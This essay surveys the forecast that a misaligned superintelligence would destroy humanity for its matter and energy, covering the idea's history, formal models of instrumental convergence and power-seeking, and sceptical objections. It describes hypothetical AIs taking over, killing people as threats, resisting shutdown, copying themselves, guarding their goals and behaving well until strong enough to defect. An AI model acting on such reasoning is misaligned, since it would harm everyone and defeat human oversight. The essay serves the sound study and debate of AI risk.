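# Would a misaligned artificial general intelligence take humanity apart for resources? The forecast, the objections, and its place among other predictions about AI

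## What is being forecast, and where did the idea come from?

Some AI researchers forecast that an AI far more capable than people, and indifferent to them, would destroy humanity in order to use the matter and energy in human bodies, the biosphere and eventually the Earth for something else. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to develop the idea, and Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still promotes it. Many people who worry about AI think it could kill everyone for different reasons, and many others don't expect it to kill everyone at all.

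### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do just about any intellectual task a skilled person can. A single such system could work on a physics problem and calm an angry customer. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a statement of the institute's position, describes the goal of the leading AI companies in similar terms.

A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, excluded Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it was good only at chess. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community. They can do things no single person can, but they are not one intellect, and at many tasks, such as holding a conversation, they do worse than a single person.

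An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* gives the example of a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness, which might find it easier to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world they would enjoy. Older writing calls such systems "unfriendly", but the LessWrong Wiki's *Unfriendly artificial intelligence* notes that their goals need not be antagonistic to human ones. Misalignment comes in degrees, and an AI could miss its developers' intentions badly but still care a little about people. The plainest form of the forecast is about an AI that does not care at all. The post *But why would the AI kill us?* sets out to explain what an AI "truly indifferent to humanity" would do, which is a narrower question than what any misaligned AI would do.

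Four outcomes need separate names.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Misaligned AI gains effectively all power, whether or not anyone dies | AI systems run the armies, power stations and data centres, and nobody can switch them off. Everyone is still alive. |
| Disempowerment | People survive but lose lasting control over their future | Governments and firms hand decisions to AI one at a time, until they can no longer take them back. |
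| Extinction | Every human dies | A plague that killed 99% of people would fall short of this, since about 80 million would remain. |
| Disassembly | AI uses human bodies, or the matter and energy people depend on, as raw material | Machines strip forests and soil for their carbon. |

An AI could take over without causing human extinction, and it could cause extinction without taking people apart for resources. Writers on the subject conflate these outcomes more often than they should. MIRI's *The Problem* states that "the expected outcome is human extinction" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. That statement is about how many people would die, and any claim about what the AI would do with their remains is separate.

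### Three forecasts

Suppose that a takeover happens and everyone dies. There are at least three accounts of why.

The raw-material forecast, or disassembly, is that the AI will take apart people, or the things that keep them alive, to use the material. The best-known slogans are based on this forecast.

The by-product forecast does not assume any such use. In this forecast, AI-run factories, power plants and computers would multiply rapidly after a takeover and make the planet uninhabitable. Similarly, engineers who flood a valley for a reservoir drown its field mice without having any use for them.

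In the threat forecast, the AI kills people because they might stop it by cutting its power, bombing its data centres or building a rival AI. It kills them to win, or to stay in charge afterwards.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, comes closest to distinguishing these. It lists killing that helps a takeover succeed or helps the AI keep power, and adds that failed attempts along the way might also kill many people. It lists industrial expansion separately, but under that heading it groups boiling the oceans with disassembling the biosphere for energy or material. Boiling the oceans would be a side effect of heavy industry, whereas an AI that disassembled the biosphere for material would be doing it to get the material.

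The three forecasts depend on different facts, so each needs its own test. The raw-material forecast depends on what human bodies, the biosphere and the Earth are worth to an AI that could also mine asteroids. The by-product forecast depends on how fast the AI expands, how much heat that produces, and whether the AI would accept any delay to spare people. The threat forecast depends on whether people can still harm the AI, so it weakens as the AI grows more secure. Showing that a human body contains very little of value would weaken the raw-material forecast but not the other two.

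### Before the atoms: rebels, successors and grey goo

The fear that machines will supplant people is older than the computer. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) opens with the novelist Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and wanted every one of them destroyed. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill every human but one. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machines would probably soon surpass human powers and that people should expect them to take control. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good described what he later named the intelligence explosion, in which a machine good enough to design a better machine starts a cycle where each improvement leads to more. He thought the result could be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race".

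The machines in these accounts are rebels, successors or rulers. In Muehlhauser's telling, none of them uses people as material. The closest match in the timeline is Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a self-improving program spreads through computer networks and comes to seek resources and its own survival as means to other ends.

The idea that machines might use the living world as raw material came from a separate worry about nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could build copies of themselves, and warned that a runaway strain might consume the biosphere before anyone could stop it. This worry was nicknamed "grey goo". Grey goo has no plan and needs no more intelligence than mould. The later forecast keeps the consumption of matter but adds a planner with a goal. The two worries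 stayed closely linked for years. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) named nanotechnology and machine intelligence together as the transforming technologies that brought unprecedented risks and opportunities.

### An argument on a mailing list, March 1999

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote to the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991 and hosted discussions about future technology. In March 1999, a thread about Yudkowsky's ideas turned to how a superintelligence would treat people. Brown (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quoted Yudkowsky's view that the outcome was "a fifty-fifty coinflip" and thought that too gloomy. Brown reasoned that if self-improvement was so easy that one AI could quickly become all-powerful, the AI would move past nanotechnology to something more exotic before anyone noticed. He could not imagine it caring about "something as prosaic as its supply of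 atoms".

Bostrom (1999) answered the next day by asking why not. If the AI was better off with these atoms, "however slightly", everyone could die unless people had been wise enough to make sure it was ethical.

The words "however slightly" are central to Bostrom's argument. A small gain from using human atoms would be enough, because an AI that is truly indifferent to people would count their deaths as no loss. This holds even if the AI has plenty of other atoms and does not prize human ones.

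Brown replied two days later with an argument that is good but little known. He wrote that atoms are mostly useful for clumsy things such as electronic computers. A superintelligence could turn a few cubic metres of matter into a computer within hours and move into it. After that it might think 10¹² times faster than a person, and at that speed a three-day wait for more matter would feel like eight billion years. So it would go elsewhere, either into a custom-made reality, if physics allows one, or to an extreme environment such as the surface of a neutron star. Brown saw little reason for it to bother with the Earth in either case.

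The weak point in Brown's argument is that an AI can leave Earth and still take its resources. Software copies easily, as Bostrom would stress in 2003, and a copy (or a much less intelligent machine) could stay behind and take the planet apart at whatever pace physics allows. Still, Brown had a point, because an AI is "better off" only if it gains more than it gives up, including time. Neither man tried to say how large the gain or the losses would be.

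This exchange is an early statement of the idea but may not be the first. Subscribers had agreed to keep the list's earliest discussions private, according to Muehlhauser, so the idea may have originated in messages that few people can read.

### Paperclips

The most famous illustration, the paperclip maximiser, appeared four years later in Bostrom's 2003 paper, which mentions it briefly twice. Bostrom first uses it only as an example of a strange goal. He writes that artificial minds need not share human motives, so a superintelligence could have the sole aim of making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that aim. Later he uses it as an example of an accident, in which a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system and the AI sets about turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

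Paperclips are only an example, and a deliberately silly one, chosen to show that an AI could destroy the Earth without having a hostile goal. The passage implies that people would die too, but does not say so. Bostrom nevertheless judged, in a paper he described as a "cartoonish sketch", that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, partly because it could protect people against the misuse of nanotechnology.

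### "Made out of atoms"

The line people quote most comes from a chapter by Yudkowsky. He sent a draft to several mailing lists in June 2006, in an email with the subject line *Two draft papers*, and a later draft is dated 31 August 2006. Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković.

Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* describes an AI that obtains molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things from individual atoms, within about a week. It could then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Yudkowsky admitted that he had only thought up this scenario. It is the background to his famous sentence, which says that the AI neither hates people nor loves them, but they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something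 else". Readers usually see the sentence without the scenario, although it depends on the assumption that the AI already has the power to rearrange everything. The open question is then whether the AI has any reason to make an exception for people.

MIRI quotes the line in its FAQ, but its writers have also made the case by emphasizing people's surroundings rather than their bodies. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) traced the danger to the fact that "human survival requires scarce resources", and gave the example of AIs that harvest all available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. In this version, people freeze or starve because the sunlight and fuel go elsewhere, without any machine having to touch a human body. This still counts as disassembly, since the AI takes what people live on, and it is easier to defend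 because the Sun's output is a far larger resource than eight billion bodies.

### Two books

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to general readers. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, called the book curious and dense, and noted that it had become a best-seller. A summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists the three kinds of "malignant failure" that Bostrom described. In perverse instantiation, the AI fulfils its goal in a way that would appal its designers, as in the example of the people in jars. In infrastructure profusion, it turns more and more of the world it can reach into equipment for serving its goal, as in the paperclip example. In mind crime, it mistreats conscious beings that exist only as simulations inside its computers. Of the three, infrastructure profusion leads most directly to disassembly.

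By 2016 Yudkowsky had combined the two images. Caplan (2016), an economist and a sceptic, reproduced Yudkowsky's challenge to him: a paperclip maximiser does not hate you, but it could make paperclips from your atoms, so leaving you alive has an "opportunity cost", the economist's term for what one gives up by not putting a thing to its best other use. This claim is more careful than the slogan. It also raises the question Brown and Bostrom had left open in 1999, because an opportunity cost can be enormous or too small to notice. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found some of the rest too full of jargon to judge.

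In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, noted that Yudkowsky had been making the case for almost two decades. The book's fifth chapter deals with what a superintelligence would want and what that would mean for people. The chapter's companion web page, *Its Favorite Things*, lists questions that the chapter takes up, including what motive an AI would have for wiping people out and why it would not just leave them alone in so big a universe. The second question is very nearly Brown's objection. The page's answers rest on the claims that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a small amount.

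### Why the question is live in late 2026

In 2010 Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, and that they could not be confident anyone would build one within a few decades. As of December 2026 no public system is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research, so machines have begun to help design better machines, as Good expected in 1959.

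## Why would an AI that is indifferent to people destroy them?

The raw-material forecast rests on an argument with four premises:

1. An AI, or a group of AIs, becomes able to overpower humanity.
2. Its goals give human survival no weight.
3. At least one of its goals is open-ended, meaning that more resources always serve it a little better.
4. Using human bodies, or the things people live on, yields more than it costs.

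The conclusion is that the AI uses them, and people die.

The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical statement of the case for AI catastrophe, with premises and a conclusion. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* is one reply. It opens with the caveat that people who expect disaster came to that view by weighing many lines of evidence, not by a neat deduction. The four premises above are only about resources, while the paper's conclusion also covers an AI that kills people because they are a threat.

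### A small model

Suppose that an AI gives each possible future a score:

score = v(R) + w × S

R is the amount of matter and energy the AI controls, and v(R) is how well its goals do with that amount. S is the value of human survival, which drops to zero if people die, and w is the weight that the AI's goals put on it. Premise 3 means that v(R) goes up whenever R goes up. Let g be the net gain in premise 4: whatever the AI would get from human bodies, farmland or sunlight, minus what it would spend to get it. The AI takes these resources if

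v(R + g) − v(R) > w × S

The simplest case is an AI that values every unit of energy equally. Suppose it already controls a trillion units and could gain one more by clearing the Earth. If it places no value on human survival, it clears the Earth for the extra unit. If it values human survival at two units, clearing the Earth would be a net loss of one unit, so it leaves people alone.

The conclusion therefore follows from the premises if the AI always picks the future with the highest score. That assumption is not on the list, and some proposals for safer AI try to make it false, for example by building a system that stops once a result is good enough. In the model, the size of the gain makes no difference when w is zero, but it can determine the outcome once w is even slightly above zero.

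### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom asks readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. Nearly every point on the graph is a possible mind, including a superintelligence that only wants to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis supports premise 2, which would be false if a mind far cleverer than ours would also be kinder, as many people expect.

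The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday, which he ignores. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner. Bostrom argues similarly that even if there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

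Bostrom allows a few exceptions, though they hardly matter here. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It counters the claim that a superintelligence would have to care about people, but it gives no reason to think that the AIs people actually build won't. Bostrom also said that a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. That was plausible if programmers were going to write the goals themselves. But companies now train AI on enormous amounts of human writing and have no reliable way to give it either goal, so it is much less clear which machine would be easier to build.

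### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would share certain "drives", so some of their behavior could be predicted even if they could have almost any goal. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

His main example, which he also used in a talk to AI researchers in Memphis in March 2008, was a robot built to play chess. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), describes what the robot would do if it became powerful enough. It would resist being switched off, because then it could play no more chess. It would break into other machines and copy itself so that the copies could play more games. It would also protect its goal, since it would stop playing chess if it came to prefer draughts. And it would collect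 space, time, energy and matter, because these help with nearly every goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a later piece on Omohundro's website, adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", although nobody has to program in greed or a fear of death to produce it.

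Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that the same means are useful for very different final goals. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Nobody would say that most adults have a drive to file a tax return, he pointed out, but they file because not doing so would interfere with nearly everything else they want. His list of convergent means is close to Omohundro's: staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources.

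Bostrom argued that an AI could keep seeking resources indefinitely, because mature technology makes it easier and easier to get more. A probe that can build copies of itself could spread across much of the observable universe after one successful launch. Even an AI that cared only about one small patch of space could use distant resources to defend the patch or to work out how best to arrange it. The goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could also lead an AI to keep using resources. After making them, it could keep recounting them to be a little surer that there were 32, as long as it lost nothing it cared about by checking. The dispute over premise 3 is about whether real AIs would behave like this.

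Bostrom also argued that an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people for years if that is the best way to get more digits. If its situation changes so that it expects more digits from destroying humanity, it will destroy humanity. Its good behaviour while it is weak is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. He adds in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

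An AI that seeks resources would not necessarily kill everyone. People and companies seek resources all the time, mostly by working and trading. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* accounts for this by requiring a stronger condition, "catastrophic" instrumental convergence, in which a wide variety of goals favours plans that kill all humans. The argument needs Premises 1 and 2 to get from seeking resources to killing everyone. The risk of failure or some concern for the victims stops most people who could get rich by robbery. An AI that could overpower humanity and gave human survival no weight would have neither restraint. Bostrom himself cautioned that an AI with rivals of similar power might behave quite differently, in ways that nobody yet understood well.

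### A toy universe

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts Omohundro's reasoning into mathematical form. Its model consists of an agent and a universe divided into separate regions. The agent acts in each region, and some actions use up resources while others produce them. The agent scores the final state of the universe by adding up the values it assigns to the regions. It is indifferent to a region if that region's value is the same whatever happens there.

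They call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything it uses and leaves something over. Building solar panels is their example, because panels eventually return more energy than they take to make. If a region offers a cheap lunch, and the resources gained would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every one of the agent's best plans extracts something from that region, even though the agent is indifferent to it. A further theorem shows that an agent that cares about the region a little still extracts something if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose, by its own values, in the region itself.

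The theorem would hold even if the agent extracted only the energy from one solar panel in a desert, which is far from killing everyone. The paper's worked example, the Bit Universe, goes further. Each region is a row of cells set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to flip a cell from 0 to 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

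In this example, people occupy a region of four cells that the agent does not care about, and the agent has its own region of four cells, all set to 0. If it leaves the people alone, it has to burn two of its own cells to flip the other two to 1, and it scores 2. If it burns the people's cells instead, it gets enough energy to flip all four of its own and scores 4, twice as much as when it spares them.

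Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that an agent following its best plans always burns all of the people's cells, or all but one, as long as the other regions start with at least as many 0s as the people's region has cells. This condition stands in for premise 3, since it guarantees that the agent has a use for every unit of energy. If the other regions had only one 0, the agent could use only one unit and would have no reason to burn the rest of the cells.

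Giving the people's region some weight doesn't protect it in this example. The agent now wants 1s there too, so it flips or burns nearly every 0, which would destroy an arrangement that suited the people because it mixed 0s and 1s. This is a fair warning that an AI can care about a place in the wrong way. However, the result depends on the agent caring about the number of 1s. If it put enough weight on keeping the row as it found it, it would leave the row alone.

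The model's agent is also unrealistic because it always finds the best plan, as if it knew everything, and is not part of the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge both points and say that their model cannot show when a real, limited AI would start to behave like this.

### Soares's three motives

Soares later made the case without any mathematics in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he gives an indifferent AI three motives.

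One reason is the chemical energy stored in plants and animals, which an AI could burn as fuel. Soares recalls that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, but warns that he has not checked the figure for years. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give rough values that match this ratio, about 10⁸ joules for the biomass and 10⁷ joules for the daily sunlight. Burning the biosphere would therefore provide only about ten days' worth of sunlight, once, but Soares thinks an AI would want that energy early. The expansion of the universe is constantly carrying galaxies out of reach, so an AI that starts slightly sooner can reach more of them.

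Another motive is the Sun's energy. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might build a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical shell of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. The Earth would then freeze, even if the AI had no use for the material in human bodies.

The remaining motive is to prevent competition. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which could rival the first even though people themselves might not. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill people than to monitor them indefinitely while they tried to evade it. He describes this as disassembling people for parts, although the motive is the one in the threat forecast.

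Soares calls the outcome "overdetermined", meaning that it has more than one sufficient reason. Even if the biosphere weren't worth burning, the AI would still want the Sun, and if it left the Sun alone, it would still want to prevent a rival. An objection that removes one motive therefore leaves the others in place, so the case is stronger than the slogan about atoms suggests.

But all three motives depend on premise 2. An AI that cared enough about people could leave the forests standing, let some sunlight through and accept the trouble of policing attempts to build a rival. So the outcome is overdetermined only if the AI is indifferent, and a good objection to the claim that it is indifferent would count against all three motives.

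### The billionaire and the 77 dollars

A common reply is that a superintelligence would not need the Earth because the universe is full of matter and energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute a version of this reply to the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued in 2015 that powerful agents would leave humanity alone for this reason.

In the small model, abundance means that R is very large, which changes nothing if w is zero. Extra resources may be worth less and less to an AI that already has a lot, but premise 3 guarantees that they are still worth something. The AI also doesn't have to choose between the Earth and the asteroids, because it can take both. As Soares points out, the energy in the biosphere should be compared with the energy needed to collect it, not with the energy in the Sun.

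Yudkowsky put this in terms of money in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, which MIRI published on its website. Seen from the Sun, the Earth takes up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would give up that fraction of the Sun's energy if it left a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77.18. Arnault can afford to give a stranger that much, but that does not mean he will.

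Some billionaires give away a great deal of money, but Yudkowsky's point is about whether any one particular cause receives it. If Arnault gave $77 each to causes picked at random, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that. Whether he pays for something depends on whether he wants it. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want people to live, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

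This is a good answer to the claim that abundance alone will protect people, but it also shows how little an AI would give up by protecting them. If the gap in the collectors were its only loss, an AI would leave it open as long as it valued human survival at more than about one part in two billion of its resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this the main point of his reply to Soares, arguing that when the sacrifice is so small, even a tiny preference for or against people could decide whether they survive.

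### Why expect no concern at all?

Soares accepts that his three motives alone do not show that people will die. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he acknowledged, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that the argument also needs the premise that AI is unlikely to care about people at all. He did not defend that premise there.

He also concedes that an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity rather than keep the original, and he counts that as death. His argument therefore requires the AI to give no weight to the people alive at the time, though it could still have some trace of human values.

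*The Problem*, which MIRI reposted on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, makes the fullest case for the premise. It starts with how companies make AI. Engineers write a learning algorithm, which adjusts a huge network of numbers until the network performs well. The engineers do not write the network's goals and cannot read them from the numbers afterwards. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who compares writing the algorithm to "designing the principle of evolution".

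MIRI divides the problem of giving an AI the right goals into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue. Inner alignment means getting the AI to adopt a chosen goal. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because training rewards an AI's behaviour without directly setting its goals. Natural selection, for example, favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, an AI may learn to pursue things that accompanied reward during training but produce very different results once it has more power.

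*Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, gives a more concrete account of how this might happen. Suppose a person trains an AI by marking its answers good or bad. The AI might learn to answer honestly, or to give the answer this person will think is correct. Both earn the same marks when the person is right, but the second earns better marks when the person is wrong, so over time training favours it. Karnofsky assumes that developers take no specific countermeasures.

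MIRI also doubts that testing would expose the problem. An AI with bad goals has a strong reason to behave well until it has a real chance to take over, and its developers cannot safely give it that chance as a test. MIRI compares training to teaching a tiger not to eat you, because the tiger learns which actions get it whipped without coming to care whether you live.

These are strong reasons to think that developers could miss their target, but weaker reasons to think that the resulting AI would put no weight on people at all. To support the second conclusion, MIRI relies mainly on the claim that most possible goals would be very bad for humans. It compares the possible outcomes to lottery tickets, most of which lose. But training does not draw a goal at random from all possible goals. It shapes a system on human writing and human approval, which might leave some concern for people along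 with many other things. MIRI's own analogy supports both the worry and this objection, since natural selection failed to make people care about spreading their genes above all else, but most people still love their children.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from everything they read, a habit they suspect is a human quirk. Even if an AI came to care about people a little, they argue, it would have to care in exactly the right way. People who value nature might still want to get rid of the parasites that eat other animals alive, and an AI that valued people might likewise want to change humans. Or it might count nearly every living thing as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber all other animals.

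Their list of ways that an AI's slight concern for people could go wrong includes some in which humanity survives. In one, the AI builds a small habitable world and grants people's spiteful wishes along with their kind ones. In another, it holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. These futures would be bad, but they are examples of disempowerment and do not support the claim that an AI would use people as raw material.

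*The Problem* also describes three ways a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill people, and they match the raw-material, threat and by-product forecasts. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon. That figure covers every route to extinction, and MIRI gives no separate estimate for the raw-material route.

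## Would an advanced AI have goals that always call for more resources?

The raw-material forecast depends on the AI having at least one open-ended goal, meaning one it could always achieve a little better with more resources. An AI that wanted only what one power station could supply would have far less reason to take people's farmland, sunlight or bodies. Because nobody can inspect the goals of a superintelligence that does not exist yet, researchers who argue formally for this premise treat the agent's goals as unknown and count how many possible goals would favour gaining power.

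### Counting goals

Suppose a machine can turn left, where a switch shuts it down for good, or right, into a building where it can settle in any of three rooms. It cares only about where it ends up, and nobody knows which places it likes. If we assign four different scores at random to shutdown and the three rooms, there are 24 possible arrangements. Shutdown gets the top score in six of them and a room gets it in the other 18, so the machine would do best by turning right under three-quarters of these goals. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99%.

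Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general version. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling it among the states. Suppose the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind another. Then, under fairly mild conditions, at least as many shuffles favour the action with more options as favour the other. They apply this reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while a living player can keep up thousands of patterns of movement, so most ways of assigning rewards favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

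They also give power a number. Take each possible goal, work out the best the agent could do from a given state, and average the results. If every score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 1/2 on average, because there is only one score to draw. Two rooms are worth 2/3 and three are worth 3/4, because the agent can pick the best of them. The full definition is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

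V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent cannot affect it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step the agent has to wait. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Nothing in this model resembles a fear of death or a lust for power. Leaving out such motives was part of the model's purpose, since some sceptics think people worry about power-hungry AI only because they imagine machines as human. Turner and colleagues cite the psychologist Steven Pinker among the sceptics.

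The proof is about options, and applying it to resources takes a further step. Money, energy and computers all let an agent bring about more outcomes, which is a reason to expect most goals to favour them too. Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture that agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else. They say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why such agents would disempower others. In one of their examples, an agent is in a room with a vase, and most goals favour not breaking it straight away, since breaking it would rule out every future in which it is still whole. The same reasoning could favour keeping humanity alive, because extinction would be much harder to reverse than a broken vase.

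### From useful to likely

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that an AI wouldn't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. A billion dollars would help him with many things, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire because he values the money less than the time it would take. An AI would also have to weigh benefits against drawbacks, and what counts as a drawback depends on what it wants.

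Gallow then supposes that a superintelligence gets its desires at random and can have desires about anything, including its own actions. An AI that most wants to calculate digits of pi could also dislike interrupting the calculation to repurpose humanity's atoms. Gallow proves that in any single decision, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse. He does find that random desires are somewhat biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that lead to more choices later, and, in many cases, acts that keep the AI's present desires in place. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the usual argument for the last of these biases and holds that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and still let its goals change.

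Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or even survival. His example of Russian roulette shows that a preference for more choices is different from a preference for staying alive. At each turn, the AI can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death and, if it survives, choose again. Only one of its many possible plans stops at the first turn, so an AI with random desires would probably play. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

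Gallow's result for single decisions has little bearing on resources, which are useful for what one can do with them later. It also depends on desires being drawn at random, whereas an AI that had come to want digits of pi could well want more computers to calculate them. So Gallow shows that rationality and random desires are not enough to make an AI seek resources. He says himself that experiments are needed to find out whether the desires that training produces are enough.

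### From some power to all of it

David Thorstad, another philosopher, objects to a later step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), he grants that AI agents might seek some power but asks why they would seek a catastrophic amount. He writes that he hopes to be paid every month but would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may want power without wanting to obliterate its rivals, since it may care at least modestly about their people.

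In the small model from the previous section, w, the weight on other people, keeps Thorstad from robbing the bank. He can always use more money, so premise 3 may well be true of him. His objection is therefore to premise 2 rather than premise 3, and it does not apply to an AI that gives people no weight.

He also has two objections to the theorem itself, first raised in an earlier version of the paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and these do bear on open-ended goals. One replaces the shutdown switch in the toy example with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless inner states in which the machine can only count sheep and from which it can never return. If there are three rooms on the right and 997 states in Dreamland, 99.7% of the shuffled goals favour Dreamland. Engineers could then make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which nobody believes. If instead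 a clever machine would notice that its sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states isn't what matters.

The second answer is surely right, but it weakens the theorem less than Thorstad suggests. The count should include only outcomes that differ in how well they meet the agent's goals. For most goals about the outside world, many outcomes there would differ in this way, and hardly any among the sheep would. But nobody can count those outcomes without knowing something about the goals, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to work without such knowledge.

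Thorstad's other objection is that the share of shuffled goals that favour power is a poor guide to the chance that training will produce such a goal. He gives helping an old woman across the road a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have turned out as one. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her, most shuffles now favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward and that some shuffles may be more likely than others.

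### The temptation of near-total power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers a partial defence. It measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities the agent can give to different outcomes. If one position offers the agent every option that another does, and a little more in every direction, then almost any goal favours the first position. Having more money or energy sometimes puts an agent in such a position.

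But often neither of two positions is simply more powerful. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a one-in-four chance. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should take the first position and rule the disaster out, because the second would leave at least a one-in-twelve chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a one-in-four chance of getting that outcome instead of one in nine. Nobody could predict which position an agent will choose without knowing which type of agent it is.

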